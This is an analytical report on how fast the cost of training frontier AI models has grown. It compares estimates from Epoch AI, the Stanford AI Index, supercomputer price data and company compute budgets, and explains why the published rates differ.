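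None of the published tests changed the start date of October 2015. In the 2023 data, starting about two years later raised the estimated annual growth for all systems from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 3.8. A single trend line also gives the average growth over the whole period, which can differ from growth at the end.

In Epoch AI's compute data, for example, a straight line fitted to the frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, without the two outlying Go systems, rises by a factor of 5.3 per year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.9 to 5.7. A line that bends around 2018 fits much better, beating the straight line in every bootstrap resample even after a penalty for its extra parameters. After the bend, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 per year, well below the straight line's interval, so that interval was a poor guide to recent growth even though it was a reasonable estimate of average growth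 since 2010.

Training costs could have departed from their earlier trend too, but upward. Epoch AI's latest figure for cost growth is 3.5 times per year, above the 2024 study's upper limit of 2.9.

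## The Stanford AI Index cost figures and the growth they imply

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index, an annual report whose estimates of training costs appear often in the press. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions give dollar figures for selected models, but their sections on training cost contain no annual growth rate. Readers have to calculate one by comparing two models. Some pairs of well-known models in the Index imply a slight fall in cost, while others imply more than 50-fold growth per year.

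### Three editions of estimates

The first figures appeared in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. The Index's own team estimated the cost of training 23 large language and multimodal models, using the hardware and training time that developers had disclosed. When the training time was missing, the team calculated it from training compute, chip speed and utilization. It also marked each estimate as probably too high, probably too low or about right.

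Epoch AI took over the cost estimates for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Its researchers started with models released since September 2015 and kept those with more training compute than the median model in a two-year window around each model's release. That left 138 models, of which 48 had enough public information for a cost estimate. They estimated the cost of these 48 using archived cloud rental prices.

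The Index estimates training costs from cloud prices, which is why it puts GPT-4 at $78 million while the 2024 study's amortized estimate is $40 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used cloud prices again, revised some older figures and added newer models.

| Model | Published | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | not given | $930 | $670 |
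| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $1.8 million | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | $11.4 million | $6.4 million | $6 million |
| PaLM | April 2022 | $8.0 million | $12.4 million | $12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not given | $78 million | $79 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | not given | $191 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | not given | not given | $170 million |

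The costs in the 2024 and 2025 editions are adjusted for inflation.

The 2025 edition does quote Epoch AI's growth rates for other quantities. The training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, and the price of hardware with a given performance falls by 30 percent a year. Stanford HAI did not combine the two, but together they imply a rate for cost:

2^(12 ÷ 5) × 0.70 ≈ 3.7 times per year

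This figure is rough because a doubling time anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 months would round to five, and those limits give 4.4 and 3.2 times per year. The compute trend also covers all notable models, most of which are far from the frontier.

### No training-cost section in 2026

The three earlier editions included the estimates in their research and development chapters, but that chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on training cost. It does report that the total computing capacity of AI chips supplied by the major chip designers has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022. This rate is easy to mistake for growth in training costs, but it covers all of those chips, including ones that run finished models rather than train new ones.

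Missing data may partly explain the change. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warned that companies were disclosing less about training. It named Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly released model at the time, as one of the few 2024 models whose training cost Epoch AI could estimate. A year later, Stanford HAI reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

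Analysts can estimate a run's cost without the training code, but the missing training duration matters more because they use it to count chip-hours. Without it, they can estimate chip-hours from training compute, which they calculate from the model's size and the amount of training data. When a developer withholds those too, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's benchmark scores, which adds more guesswork.

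The cost of some recent models can still be estimated. The 2026 AI Index includes an estimate of the carbon emissions from training Grok 4, and Epoch AI has separately estimated the model's cost at $490 million.

When developers keep training costs secret, estimates of cost growth can become biased as well as less certain. The three models from 2024 in the 2025 edition's main cost chart come from Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, and none come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The most expensive of the three cost $170 million to train. But Stanford HAI also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. If the developers with the largest budgets are the most secretive, the published figures will show costs leveling off even while actual costs keep rising.

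### Growth rates from pairs of models

To turn two costs into an annual rate, divide the later cost by the earlier one and take the root for the number of years between them. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023 is 34 months, or 2.83 years:

($79 million ÷ $4.3 million)^(1 ÷ 2.83) ≈ 2.8 times per year

The table applies the same formula to other pairs. The costs come from the 2025 edition, except GPT-3's, which is the less rounded $4.3 million from the 2024 edition.

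| From | To | Years between | Later cost ÷ earlier cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-3 | 2.92 | 6,400 | 20 times |
| Transformer | GPT-4 | 5.75 | 118,000 | 7.6 times |
| Transformer | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.08 | 254,000 | 5.8 times |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 2.83 | 18 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-3 | Gemini Ultra | 3.58 | 45 | 2.9 times |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.17 | 40 | 2.4 times |
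| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.33 | 2.2 | 1.8 times |
| Gemini Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.8 times |

The highest rates in this table all start from the Transformer, the Google model that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. Fortune (2024) compared Gemini Ultra's $191 million with the Transformer's $900, which implies growth of about 6.6 times per year. The Transformer was important for its design, but it was cheap to train even by 2017 standards. By Stanford HAI's figures, it took 16 times the compute of AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the Transformer, took 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet.

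A rate that starts from the Transformer therefore mixes the growth of frontier costs with the jump from a small run to a frontier one. As a rough estimate, if frontier costs had grown at the GPT-3 to GPT-4 rate of 2.8 times per year since June 2017, a frontier run that month would have cost about $215,000, or 320 times as much as the Transformer. Spread over the 5.75 years to GPT-4, that gap multiplies the annual rate by 2.7, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.8 and 7.6.

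Small models still inflate the growth rate when it is estimated by fitting a line. A log-linear regression on the ten models that Stanford HAI featured in 2024 gives growth of about 5.5 times per year. Without the two that cost less than $5,000, the Transformer and Google's BERT-Large, the rate drops to about 3.1 times per year.

Pairs that start from GPT-3 give growth rates that are much closer together, at 2.4 to 2.9 times per year. These are more reasonable estimates of growth at the frontier, though costs rose unevenly over the period. Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns* compared GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra with PaLM, the previous cost leader. In the 2024 edition's figures, cost grew only 1.7 times per year from GPT-3 to PaLM, then 5.2 times per year from PaLM to Gemini Ultra, about twice the rate for the full period.

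Growth rates are lowest when Llama 3.1 405B is the endpoint. Measured from GPT-4, training cost grew by a factor of 1.8 per year, and measured from Gemini Ultra, it fell. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Llama 3.1 405B is in the table as one of the few 2024 models with a cost estimate, and it was not necessarily the most expensive run of its time.

Errors in the cost estimates also affect the growth rate more when the gap between models is short. If Gemini Ultra's cost were off by a factor of two, the growth rate from GPT-4, released nine months earlier, could be from 1.3 to 8.2 times per year. The same error in the cost of Llama 3.1 405B would only shift the growth rate over the seven years since the Transformer to between 5.3 and 6.4 times per year.

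An error of that size is quite possible here. Cottier and colleagues estimated that amortized cost fell by a quarter from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra, whereas the AI Index figures more than double. This is partly because Cottier and colleagues priced Google's TPUs at an estimated production cost rather than at the rent Google charges customers.

### The 28-fold rise from one flagship to the next

*AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had spent an average of 28 times as much training their latest flagship models as training the previous ones. The article doesn't show the calculation, but three pairs of models in the 2025 edition of the AI Index give the same number.

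| Company | Predecessor | Latest flagship | Rise | Months between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, $4 million | GPT-4, $79 million | 20-fold | 34 | 2.9 times |
| Google | PaLM 2, $29 million | Gemini Ultra, $192 million | 6.6-fold | 7 | 26 times |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B, $3 million | Llama 3.1 405B, $170 million | 57-fold | 12 | 57 times |

The average of the three rises is 27.7. It doesn't account for how long each rise took, which was almost three years for OpenAI and seven months for Google. Tom's Hardware didn't call it an annual rate, but a reader could easily take it for one. If frontier costs had grown 28-fold per year from GPT-4 onward, a run in July 2024 would have cost $6.7 billion.

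By coincidence, the annual rates in the last column also average about 28. That average is no better as a measure of growth, because it gives Meta's single year the same weight as OpenAI's three, and Meta's rate makes up two thirds of the total. Because growth compounds, it is fairer to multiply the three rises together and convert the product to an annual rate over the combined time. This gives a 7,400-fold rise over 53 months, or 7.5 times per year.

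Even 7.5 is far too high for the frontier. GPT-4 had already cost $79 million when Google released PaLM 2 and Meta released Llama 2 70B, so much of what the two companies spent on their next models went toward catching up. Between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, the highest cost in the Index rose only from $79 million to $192 million.

The average is also sensitive to rounding and revisions. A year earlier, Stanford HAI had put the training cost of Llama 2 70B at $3.9 million. Using that figure makes Meta's rise 43-fold and lowers the average from 28-fold to 23-fold.

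### Data and authors shared with the 2024 study

The rates of 2.4 to 2.9 from GPT-3 onward are close to the 2024 study's fitted cloud-price rate of 2.5 times per year. The two analyses come from overlapping groups, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Stanford HAI credits Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, the 2024 study's first two authors, with leading the cost analysis for the 2024 edition. Two of the study's other authors, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, are from Stanford.

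The data overlap as well. According to the Index's appendix, a forthcoming Epoch AI report would continue the work with more models and hardware prices. Cottier and colleagues say their study builds on the Index, and some of the study's cloud-price estimates had already appeared in the Index. The 2025 edition refers readers to the study for its methods. If Epoch AI misjudged the chip-hours used to train GPT-4, both publications would contain the same mistake.

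The Index includes any model above the median for its time, while the study includes only models among the ten largest. Comparing the two can show how the choice of models affects the result, but it can't verify the underlying costs.

The 2023 edition, whose estimates came from the Index's own team, is the nearest thing to an outside check on the 2024 figures, but the two editions' estimates for individual models differ widely. The 2023 estimate is less than half the 2024 estimate for GPT-3 and almost twice the 2024 estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG. Over the 17 months between those two models, the 2023 estimates imply growth of 3.7 times per year and the 2024 estimates only 1.3. The 2023 estimates also stop before GPT-4, so they can't be used to check the growth rate over the period in which costs rose most.

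## Epoch AI's 2026 figure of 3.5 times per year

Epoch AI has been the main source for a current growth rate since the AI Index dropped its section on training costs. Epoch AI's published figure stayed close to 2.4 times per year until at least April 2026, but its trends dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, gives 3.5. Epoch AI doesn't document how it got the new number, though other data on its website narrow the possible explanations.

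### From 2.4 to 3.5

| Date | Page on Epoch AI's website | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Data on AI models | 2.4 times |
| April 2026 | Trends dashboard | 2.5 times |
| November 2026 | Trends dashboard | 3.5 times |
| December 2026 | Cost trend for large models | 2.4 times |

Epoch AI's September 2025 data page listed growth of 2.4 times per year under a heading about costs doubling every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8 times per year. The heading was the title of an earlier short analysis, Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*.

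In early December 2026, Epoch AI's page for that analysis still gave 2.4 times per year, beside a table of 59 models, so the website showed two different rates at once.

The dashboard's figure rose from 2.5 to 3.5 times per year in at most seven months. A few new models can't explain so fast a rise, because they barely move a line fitted to almost a decade of data. Adding Grok 4 raises the fitted growth rate only from 2.6 to 2.7 times per year, even though it cost about $500 million, ten times as much as any other model in the table. Epoch AI more likely changed the period, the set of models or the way it calculates the rate.

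The choice of rate matters for forecasts. If costs grow 3.5 times per year from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, a frontier run would cost $10 billion in December 2027. At 2.4 times per year, it would reach that cost a year later.

### What Epoch AI doesn't document

The dashboard gives the 3.5 figure in a single sentence, with no period, set of models, cost measure or confidence interval. Epoch AI's recent publications don't supply these details. Its *AI scaling* page lists work from April to November 2026, and its *Data Insights* page lists short analyses from September onward, but neither list includes anything on the growth of training costs. The closest entry, Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, is about company-wide spending.

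In its database documentation, Epoch AI defines its main cost column as amortized hardware plus energy, the same measure as in the 2024 study. The column is filled in for 225 of 3,731 models. If the 3.5 figure comes from a fit to that column, it is a growth rate for amortized cost in 2023 dollars.

The documentation also defines frontier models as the five largest by training compute at release, whereas the September 2025 page used the ten largest. That change probably didn't cause the jump, since Cottier and colleagues found similar cost growth for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20 models.

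### Checking 3.5 against compute and chip prices

Two other rates on the dashboard imply nearly the same number. Training compute has grown 5 times per year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times per year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the 3.4 from the first section. This is only a consistency check. Both inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI may have made the same division, though it doesn't say so.

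Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the compute growth rate is 4 to 6 times per year. The rate covers language models that were among the five largest at release. Epoch AI had 42 models when it used the same selection in August 2025 for *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. According to the dashboard, compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5 times per year. The trend line therefore seems to end in 2025, so the rate provides little information about training runs in 2026.

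For the price-performance rate, Epoch AI estimated how many of each of 24 chips were sold in every quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. It then divided the combined performance of each quarter's chips by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = sum of (chip performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (chip price × units sold)

A log-linear regression on the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent per year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. If the errors in the compute and price-performance rates are independent, the 90 percent range for cost growth is about 2.7 to 4.2 times per year. That range includes 3.5 and excludes 2.4, but it doesn't account for errors in the method.

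The difference in periods is one possible source of error, though probably a small one. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016. That is also growth of 1.49 times per year over the nine years.

Within the three years, performance per dollar rose only 6 percent per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If compute had grown steadily by a factor of 5 per year, costs would have risen 4.7 times per year before mid-2024 and 2.5 times per year after. Actual training costs would respond more gradually, because developers keep using chips they bought earlier.

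The two rates also count computing differently, which is a more serious problem. Epoch AI measures chip performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score for both. But Epoch AI's training compute estimates count every operation equally, regardless of precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same chips without changing the price-performance measure.

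Dividing one rate by the other then overstates cost growth. If all frontier runs had made that switch between 2020 and mid-2025 and gained the full factor of two, the 3.4 would fall to about 3.0.

The chip price data also exclude servers and networking, and they count Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. Neither choice would affect the growth rate if the proportions stayed constant, but Epoch AI doesn't test whether they did.

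The division also doesn't measure growth in acquisition cost, which doesn't depend on how long a run lasts. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used for frontier training runs, rather than the total operations in a run, was growing about 2.4 times per year. Dividing that by 1.49 implies that the cost of buying the chips grew only 1.6 times per year.

### What Epoch AI's cost estimates show

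The table of 59 models allows a more direct test. It lists amortized costs, rounded to one significant figure, from Google's translation system GNMT in September 2016 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Log-linear regressions on different parts of the table give quite different growth rates.

| Release dates | Number of models | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to December 2023 | 51 | 2.4 times (1.9 to 3.0) |
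| September 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.7 times (2.3 to 3.3) |
| January 2018 to December 2023 | 44 | 3.3 times (2.5 to 4.4) |
| January 2018 to July 2025 | 52 | 3.5 times (2.9 to 4.3) |
| January 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 4.6 times (3.5 to 6.0) |

The models released through 2023 give a rate of 2.4 times per year, the same as in the 2024 study, although the sample is larger. Dropping the models from before 2018 raises the rate to 3.3, and adding the eight models from 2024 and 2025 then raises it to 3.5. On a log scale, the later start accounts for about four fifths of the increase from 2.4 to 3.5.

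The later start drops only seven models, including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Removing those two from the full table raises its growth rate from 2.7 to 3.0 times per year. A different start date could therefore produce most of the change to 3.5, even if cost growth has not recently accelerated.

The match could be a coincidence, so it does not show that Epoch AI started its fit in 2018. Starting in 2020, when the dashboard's compute trend begins, gives a rate of 4.6 times per year. That higher rate depends partly on two models that cost about $4,000 each: the language model LUKE from 2020 and the image model ViT-G/14 from 2021. Without them, the rate since 2020 falls to 4.0. From 2023 on, the cheapest model in the table cost $2 million.

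The table also has only one entry after August 2024, Grok 4, so a rate fitted to these data can't show whether cost growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

### The most expensive runs grew more slowly

The record cost of a training run has grown more slowly than 3.5 times per year. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, held the record at $4 million in December 2019. The record then rose to $5 million with GPT-3.5, $40 million with GPT-4, $50 million with Llama 3.1 405B and $500 million with Grok 4. It grew 2.4 times per year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, and 3.0 times per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Nearly all of the increase came in two jumps, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 4.

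Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the same record using Epoch AI's database. Its chart, with data to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Over those 40 months, growth of 3.5 times per year would have multiplied the cost by about 65, and growth of 2.4 times per year by about 18.

Missing data is the most likely reason for the shortfall. Grok 4 had already reached about a tenfold rise a year earlier, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. The leading developers have kept releasing models since Grok 4 without disclosing enough to estimate their costs.

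### An automated refit with three cost measures

Fits to Epoch AI's data can produce even higher rates. *Historical Baseline* (2026), a report generated by an automated analysis pipeline, used a May 2, 2026 copy of the database. It calculated one rate from each of three cost columns, using models since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest of the preceding year.

| Cost column | Models | Growth per year | R-squared |
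|---|---|---|---|
| Main column, in 2023 dollars | 74 | 4.9 times | 0.72 |
| Cloud | 22 | 3.4 times | 0.85 |
| Upfront hardware | 27 | 2.5 times | 0.84 |

*Historical Baseline* attributes the spread to the cost measure, but the difference in samples is at least as plausible an explanation. The paper describes the comparison as "Same models, same window, same regression", yet the main column has about three times as many models as either of the others. The 2024 study, whose samples were nearly equal in size, found almost the same growth rate for all three cost measures.

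The refit also wrongly describes the main column as a blended figure closest to cloud rental. Epoch AI's documentation defines that column as amortized hardware plus energy and doesn't define the other two. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database from March 2026, lists upfront training cost and hardware acquisition cost as separate columns, so the 2.5 may not be a growth rate for the price of whole clusters.

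The rule for choosing models probably contributes to the high rate of 4.9. According to its *Data Dictionary*, the pipeline compares each model only with those released in the year before it. By late 2018 the two Go systems no longer counted, so smaller and cheaper models qualified near the start of the period. When the pipeline instead used Epoch AI's own frontier label, with no 2018 cutoff, costs grew 3.3 times per year across 56 models. To isolate the effect of the cost measure, the pipeline would have to fit all three cost columns using only the models that have all three costs.

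## Growth rates for computing clusters and company compute budgets

Few cost estimates exist for models released after Grok 4, so readers often turn to two other growth rates. The hardware cost of the largest AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of about 1.9 per year. Total spending on compute has grown by a factor of about 4 per year at Anthropic and about 3 at OpenAI. Both rates can help test published estimates of growth in training costs, though neither measures the cost of a training run.

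### The price of the largest clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. A system qualified if it stood on a single campus, had chips suited to AI training, and reached at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system at the time. They calculated growth rates from only the 57 confirmed systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they began operating.

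Pilz and colleagues used the owner's published cost where one existed. For the other systems they calculated it:

hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factors 1.64 and 1.23 are the server and networking mark-ups from the 2024 training-cost study, and 0.85 is an assumed discount for large orders. An estimate for one system could be three times too high or too low. The costs are in 2025 dollars and leave out electricity and the data center itself. This is a large omission, since servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

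The fitted hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.92 per year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.76 to 2.11. Most of the growth came from larger clusters, as the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 per year. This implies that the cost per chip grew by a factor of about 1.2 per year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and an estimated cost of $7 billion.

Many early leaders were government machines for scientific research, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million. Company-owned systems are the better comparison for frontier training, and their cost grew slightly faster, at 2.06 times per year (1.88 to 2.26). The cost of government and university systems grew only about 1.4 times per year when Pilz and colleagues ranked systems by speed at each system's fastest precision.

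As with training costs, the record rose unevenly. The fastest system cost $200 million in June 2019 and $900 million in June 2024, or growth of 1.35 times per year. Colossus then raised the figure almost eightfold in nine months. An earlier start date would probably have given a lower rate. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the later performance trend, but had too little data from those years to include them.

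The data set covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, so some of the ten largest systems in any year may be missing.

### From a cluster to a training run

Three quantities connect the price of a cluster to the amortized cost of a run on it:

cost of the run = cluster price × share of the cluster used × share of its value lost during the run

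Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which would occupy a cluster of 200,000 chips for 51 days. It estimates the cost at $490 million, or 7 percent of the price of Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts that the leading system will cost $200 billion by 2030, but a training run can cost much less than the system it uses, so this is not a forecast of training costs.

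Training costs grow faster than cluster prices because training runs are getting longer. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the largest runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year. They give this as one reason why their growth factor for cluster prices, 1.9 per year, is lower than the 2024 study's 2.4 for training costs. Their other reason is that research staff account for a growing part of development costs, but this can't explain the difference because the 2.4 covers hardware and energy, not staff. Longer runs are more than enough to explain it, since 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7.

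The share of a cluster that one run uses can change as well. Pilz and colleagues estimated the computing speed that each of the largest models needed for training by dividing its training compute by its training time and an assumed utilization of 40 percent. Throughout the period, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times that speed. Developers can use the rest for other runs, experiments or serving users. The speed needed grew by a factor of 3.4 per year and the speed of the leading company clusters by a factor of 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

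These figures allow a rough conversion. The matching cost growth for company clusters is 2.05 times per year, so if a chip loses value at a steady rate,

growth in run cost = 2.05 × (3.4 ÷ 3.0) × 1.4 ≈ 3.3 times per year

If the largest run's share of the cluster did not really change, the result is 2.9. Both results are above 2.4 and below Epoch AI's latest figure of 3.5.

The conversion is less independent than it looks because it is the compute-and-price shortcut from the first section in a different form. Multiplying 3.4 by 1.4 gives growth in training compute, and dividing 3.0 by 2.05 gives growth in computing per dollar. The conversion also relies on Epoch AI's model database and on the 2024 study's method for pricing hardware. Robi Rahman is an author of both the 2024 study and the supercomputer study, and Ben Cottier worked on the hardware costs for the latter.

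Training across several sites further weakens the link between cluster growth and training costs. Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 on more than one supercomputer, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. A developer that combines clusters can spend more on a training run without building a larger cluster, and the supercomputer data would then show no growth. The acquisition-cost fit for individual models, which gives growth of 2.5 times per year, is at least based on the cost of the hardware used to train each model.

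### Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI reported on November 18, 2026, that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The quarterly figure matches a company filing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported that compute costs had reached 58 percent of revenue. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing, gives the amount as $9.9 billion. That is $39.6 billion at an annual rate. From the middle of 2023 to the middle of the third quarter of 2026 is about 3.1 years:

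($39.6 billion ÷ $0.433 billion)^(1 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 4.2 times per year

Growth appears to have been fairly steady through 2025. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to put Anthropic's spending on training compute at $4.1 billion that year. It derived another $2.7 billion for inference (running finished models for users) from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent. The total of $6.8 billion is almost 16 times the 2023 figure, or growth of 4.0 times per year. These numbers come from projections made near the end of 2025 and may not cover exactly the same costs as the filing.

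Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That commitment can change, but OpenAI's physical capacity had reportedly been growing at the same pace. Quartz (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its capacity had tripled in a year to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI wrote the memo to argue that it was ahead of Anthropic, so it had a reason to present its capacity favorably.

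### What a compute budget pays for

Spending can rise faster than the amount of computing it buys. According to TMTPost, Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for the quarter included $5 billion for short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. If that capacity cost 50 percent extra, removing the premium would lower the bill to $8.2 billion but reduce the growth rate only from 4.2 to 4.0 times per year.

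A company's compute budget also covers clusters of different ages at many sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. Each year's bill therefore includes rent on clusters from earlier years. A company can triple its budget by adding sites, even if none is larger than its current largest.

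The most important change is probably in how companies divide their compute between research and serving users. Dwarkesh Podcast cites an Epoch AI estimate that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and puts the current share at close to half or more. If inference's share rose from 25 to 50 percent over two years while total spending tripled each year, the total would grow ninefold, but spending on research and training would grow only sixfold, or 2.4 times per year. This rate matches the 2024 study's only by coincidence, because it covers all research compute, including experiments and failed runs.

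Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a small part of that research compute, and a company may divide even that part among several models. The cost of the largest run therefore grows at the same rate as the budget only if three shares stay constant: research's share of total compute, final runs' share of research compute, and the largest run's share of the compute for all final runs.

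### A budget that triples while the largest run doubles

A hypothetical company spends $4 billion on compute in one year and $12 billion in the next. Its largest training run uses its biggest cluster, which loses value equal to 0.1 percent of its purchase price each day. This example excludes electricity.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 4.1 times |
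| Experiments and other training runs | $2.0 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.3 times |
| Largest training run | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 2.0 times |
| **Total compute budget** | **$4.0 billion** | **$12.0 billion** | **3.0 times** |
| Price of the biggest cluster | $5.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 1.6 times |
| Length of the largest run | 80 days | 100 days | 1.25 times |

In the first year, a training run lasts 80 days and uses up 8 percent of a $5 billion cluster, or $400 million. In the second year, the run lasts 100 days and uses up 10 percent of an $8 billion cluster, or $800 million. The cost doubles because the cluster is 1.6 times as expensive and the run is 1.25 times as long.

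The company's compute budget grows faster than the cost of its largest training run because the company gains many users. Serving them takes 40 percent of the budget in the first year and 55 percent in the second, while the largest run's share falls from 10 percent to 6.7 percent.

All three growth rates are correct for the same company in the same year. If they continued for five years, the budget would grow 243-fold, the cost of the largest run 32-fold and the price of the biggest cluster about 10-fold. An analyst who used the budget's growth rate to project the cost of the largest run would get a figure more than seven times too high.

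### Testing the published training-cost rates

A training run can't cost more than the company's whole compute budget, so run costs can outgrow budgets only for a limited time. Dividing a published yearly growth factor for training costs by the growth factor of a company's compute budget gives the factor by which the largest run's share of that budget would change each year.

| Growth in training cost | Yearly change in share, OpenAI (budget grows 3 times) | Yearly change in share, Anthropic (budget grows 4 times) |
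|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | × 0.53 | × 0.40 |
| 2.4 times | × 0.80 | × 0.60 |
| 3.5 times | × 1.17 | × 0.88 |
| 10 times | × 3.33 | × 2.50 |

Tenfold annual growth quickly fails this test. If the largest run started at a tenth of the company's compute budget, it would use the whole budget within two years at OpenAI and in about two and a half at Anthropic. At 3.5 times per year, the run would take about 15 years to use up OpenAI's budget, and its share of Anthropic's would shrink. Growth of 1.6 times per year is arithmetically possible, but after three years the largest run would use only 1.5 percent of OpenAI's budget and 0.6 percent of Anthropic's. A company might accept that if serving users and running experiments became much more valuable than training larger models.

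The spending figures can also show whether an estimated cost is affordable. If final runs took the same share of Anthropic's $4.1 billion in training compute in 2025 as Denain and Wu found across three other companies (9.6 to 22.6 percent), they cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion in total. The cost of a single run on the scale of Grok 4 would fall within that range. Anthropic's shares could be quite different, so this is a check on plausibility rather than an estimate for any model.

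Company compute budgets are not enough to determine whether training costs are growing by a factor of 2.4 or 3.5 per year. At OpenAI, the largest training run's share of the budget would have to fall by 20 percent each year for the first rate to hold, or rise by 17 percent for the second. Either change could happen without anyone outside the company noticing. Determining which rate is right would require a breakdown of one company's compute spending for at least two years, with the final training runs listed separately.

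## Why the published rates differ

The published rates differ because the studies covered different models and periods and priced computing differently. The table lists the main studies. Neither Lohn and Musser nor Stanford HAI gave an annual rate, so the figures beside their names are calculated from their projections and cost estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Models | Cost method | Number of models | Times per year | 90% interval |
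|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 2012 to 2017, then projected | Large, well-known systems | Cloud price | 15, for compute only | 9.7 | none |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2009 to 2022 | All milestone systems | Chip price spread over two years | 124 | 3.1 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale systems | Chip price spread over two years | 25 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2015 to 2023 | Ten largest at release | Amortized, with energy | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
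| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2015 to 2023 | Ten largest at release | Cloud price | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 2015 to 2023 | Ten largest at release | Acquisition | 40 | 2.5 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | 2020 to 2024 | GPT-3 and one later model | Cloud price | 2 per pair | 2.4 to 2.9 | none |
| *Historical Baseline*, 2026 | 2018 to 2026 | Ten largest of the preceding year | Amortized, with energy | 74 | 4.9 | not given |
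| Epoch AI, 2026 | not given | not given | not given | not given | 3.5 | not given |

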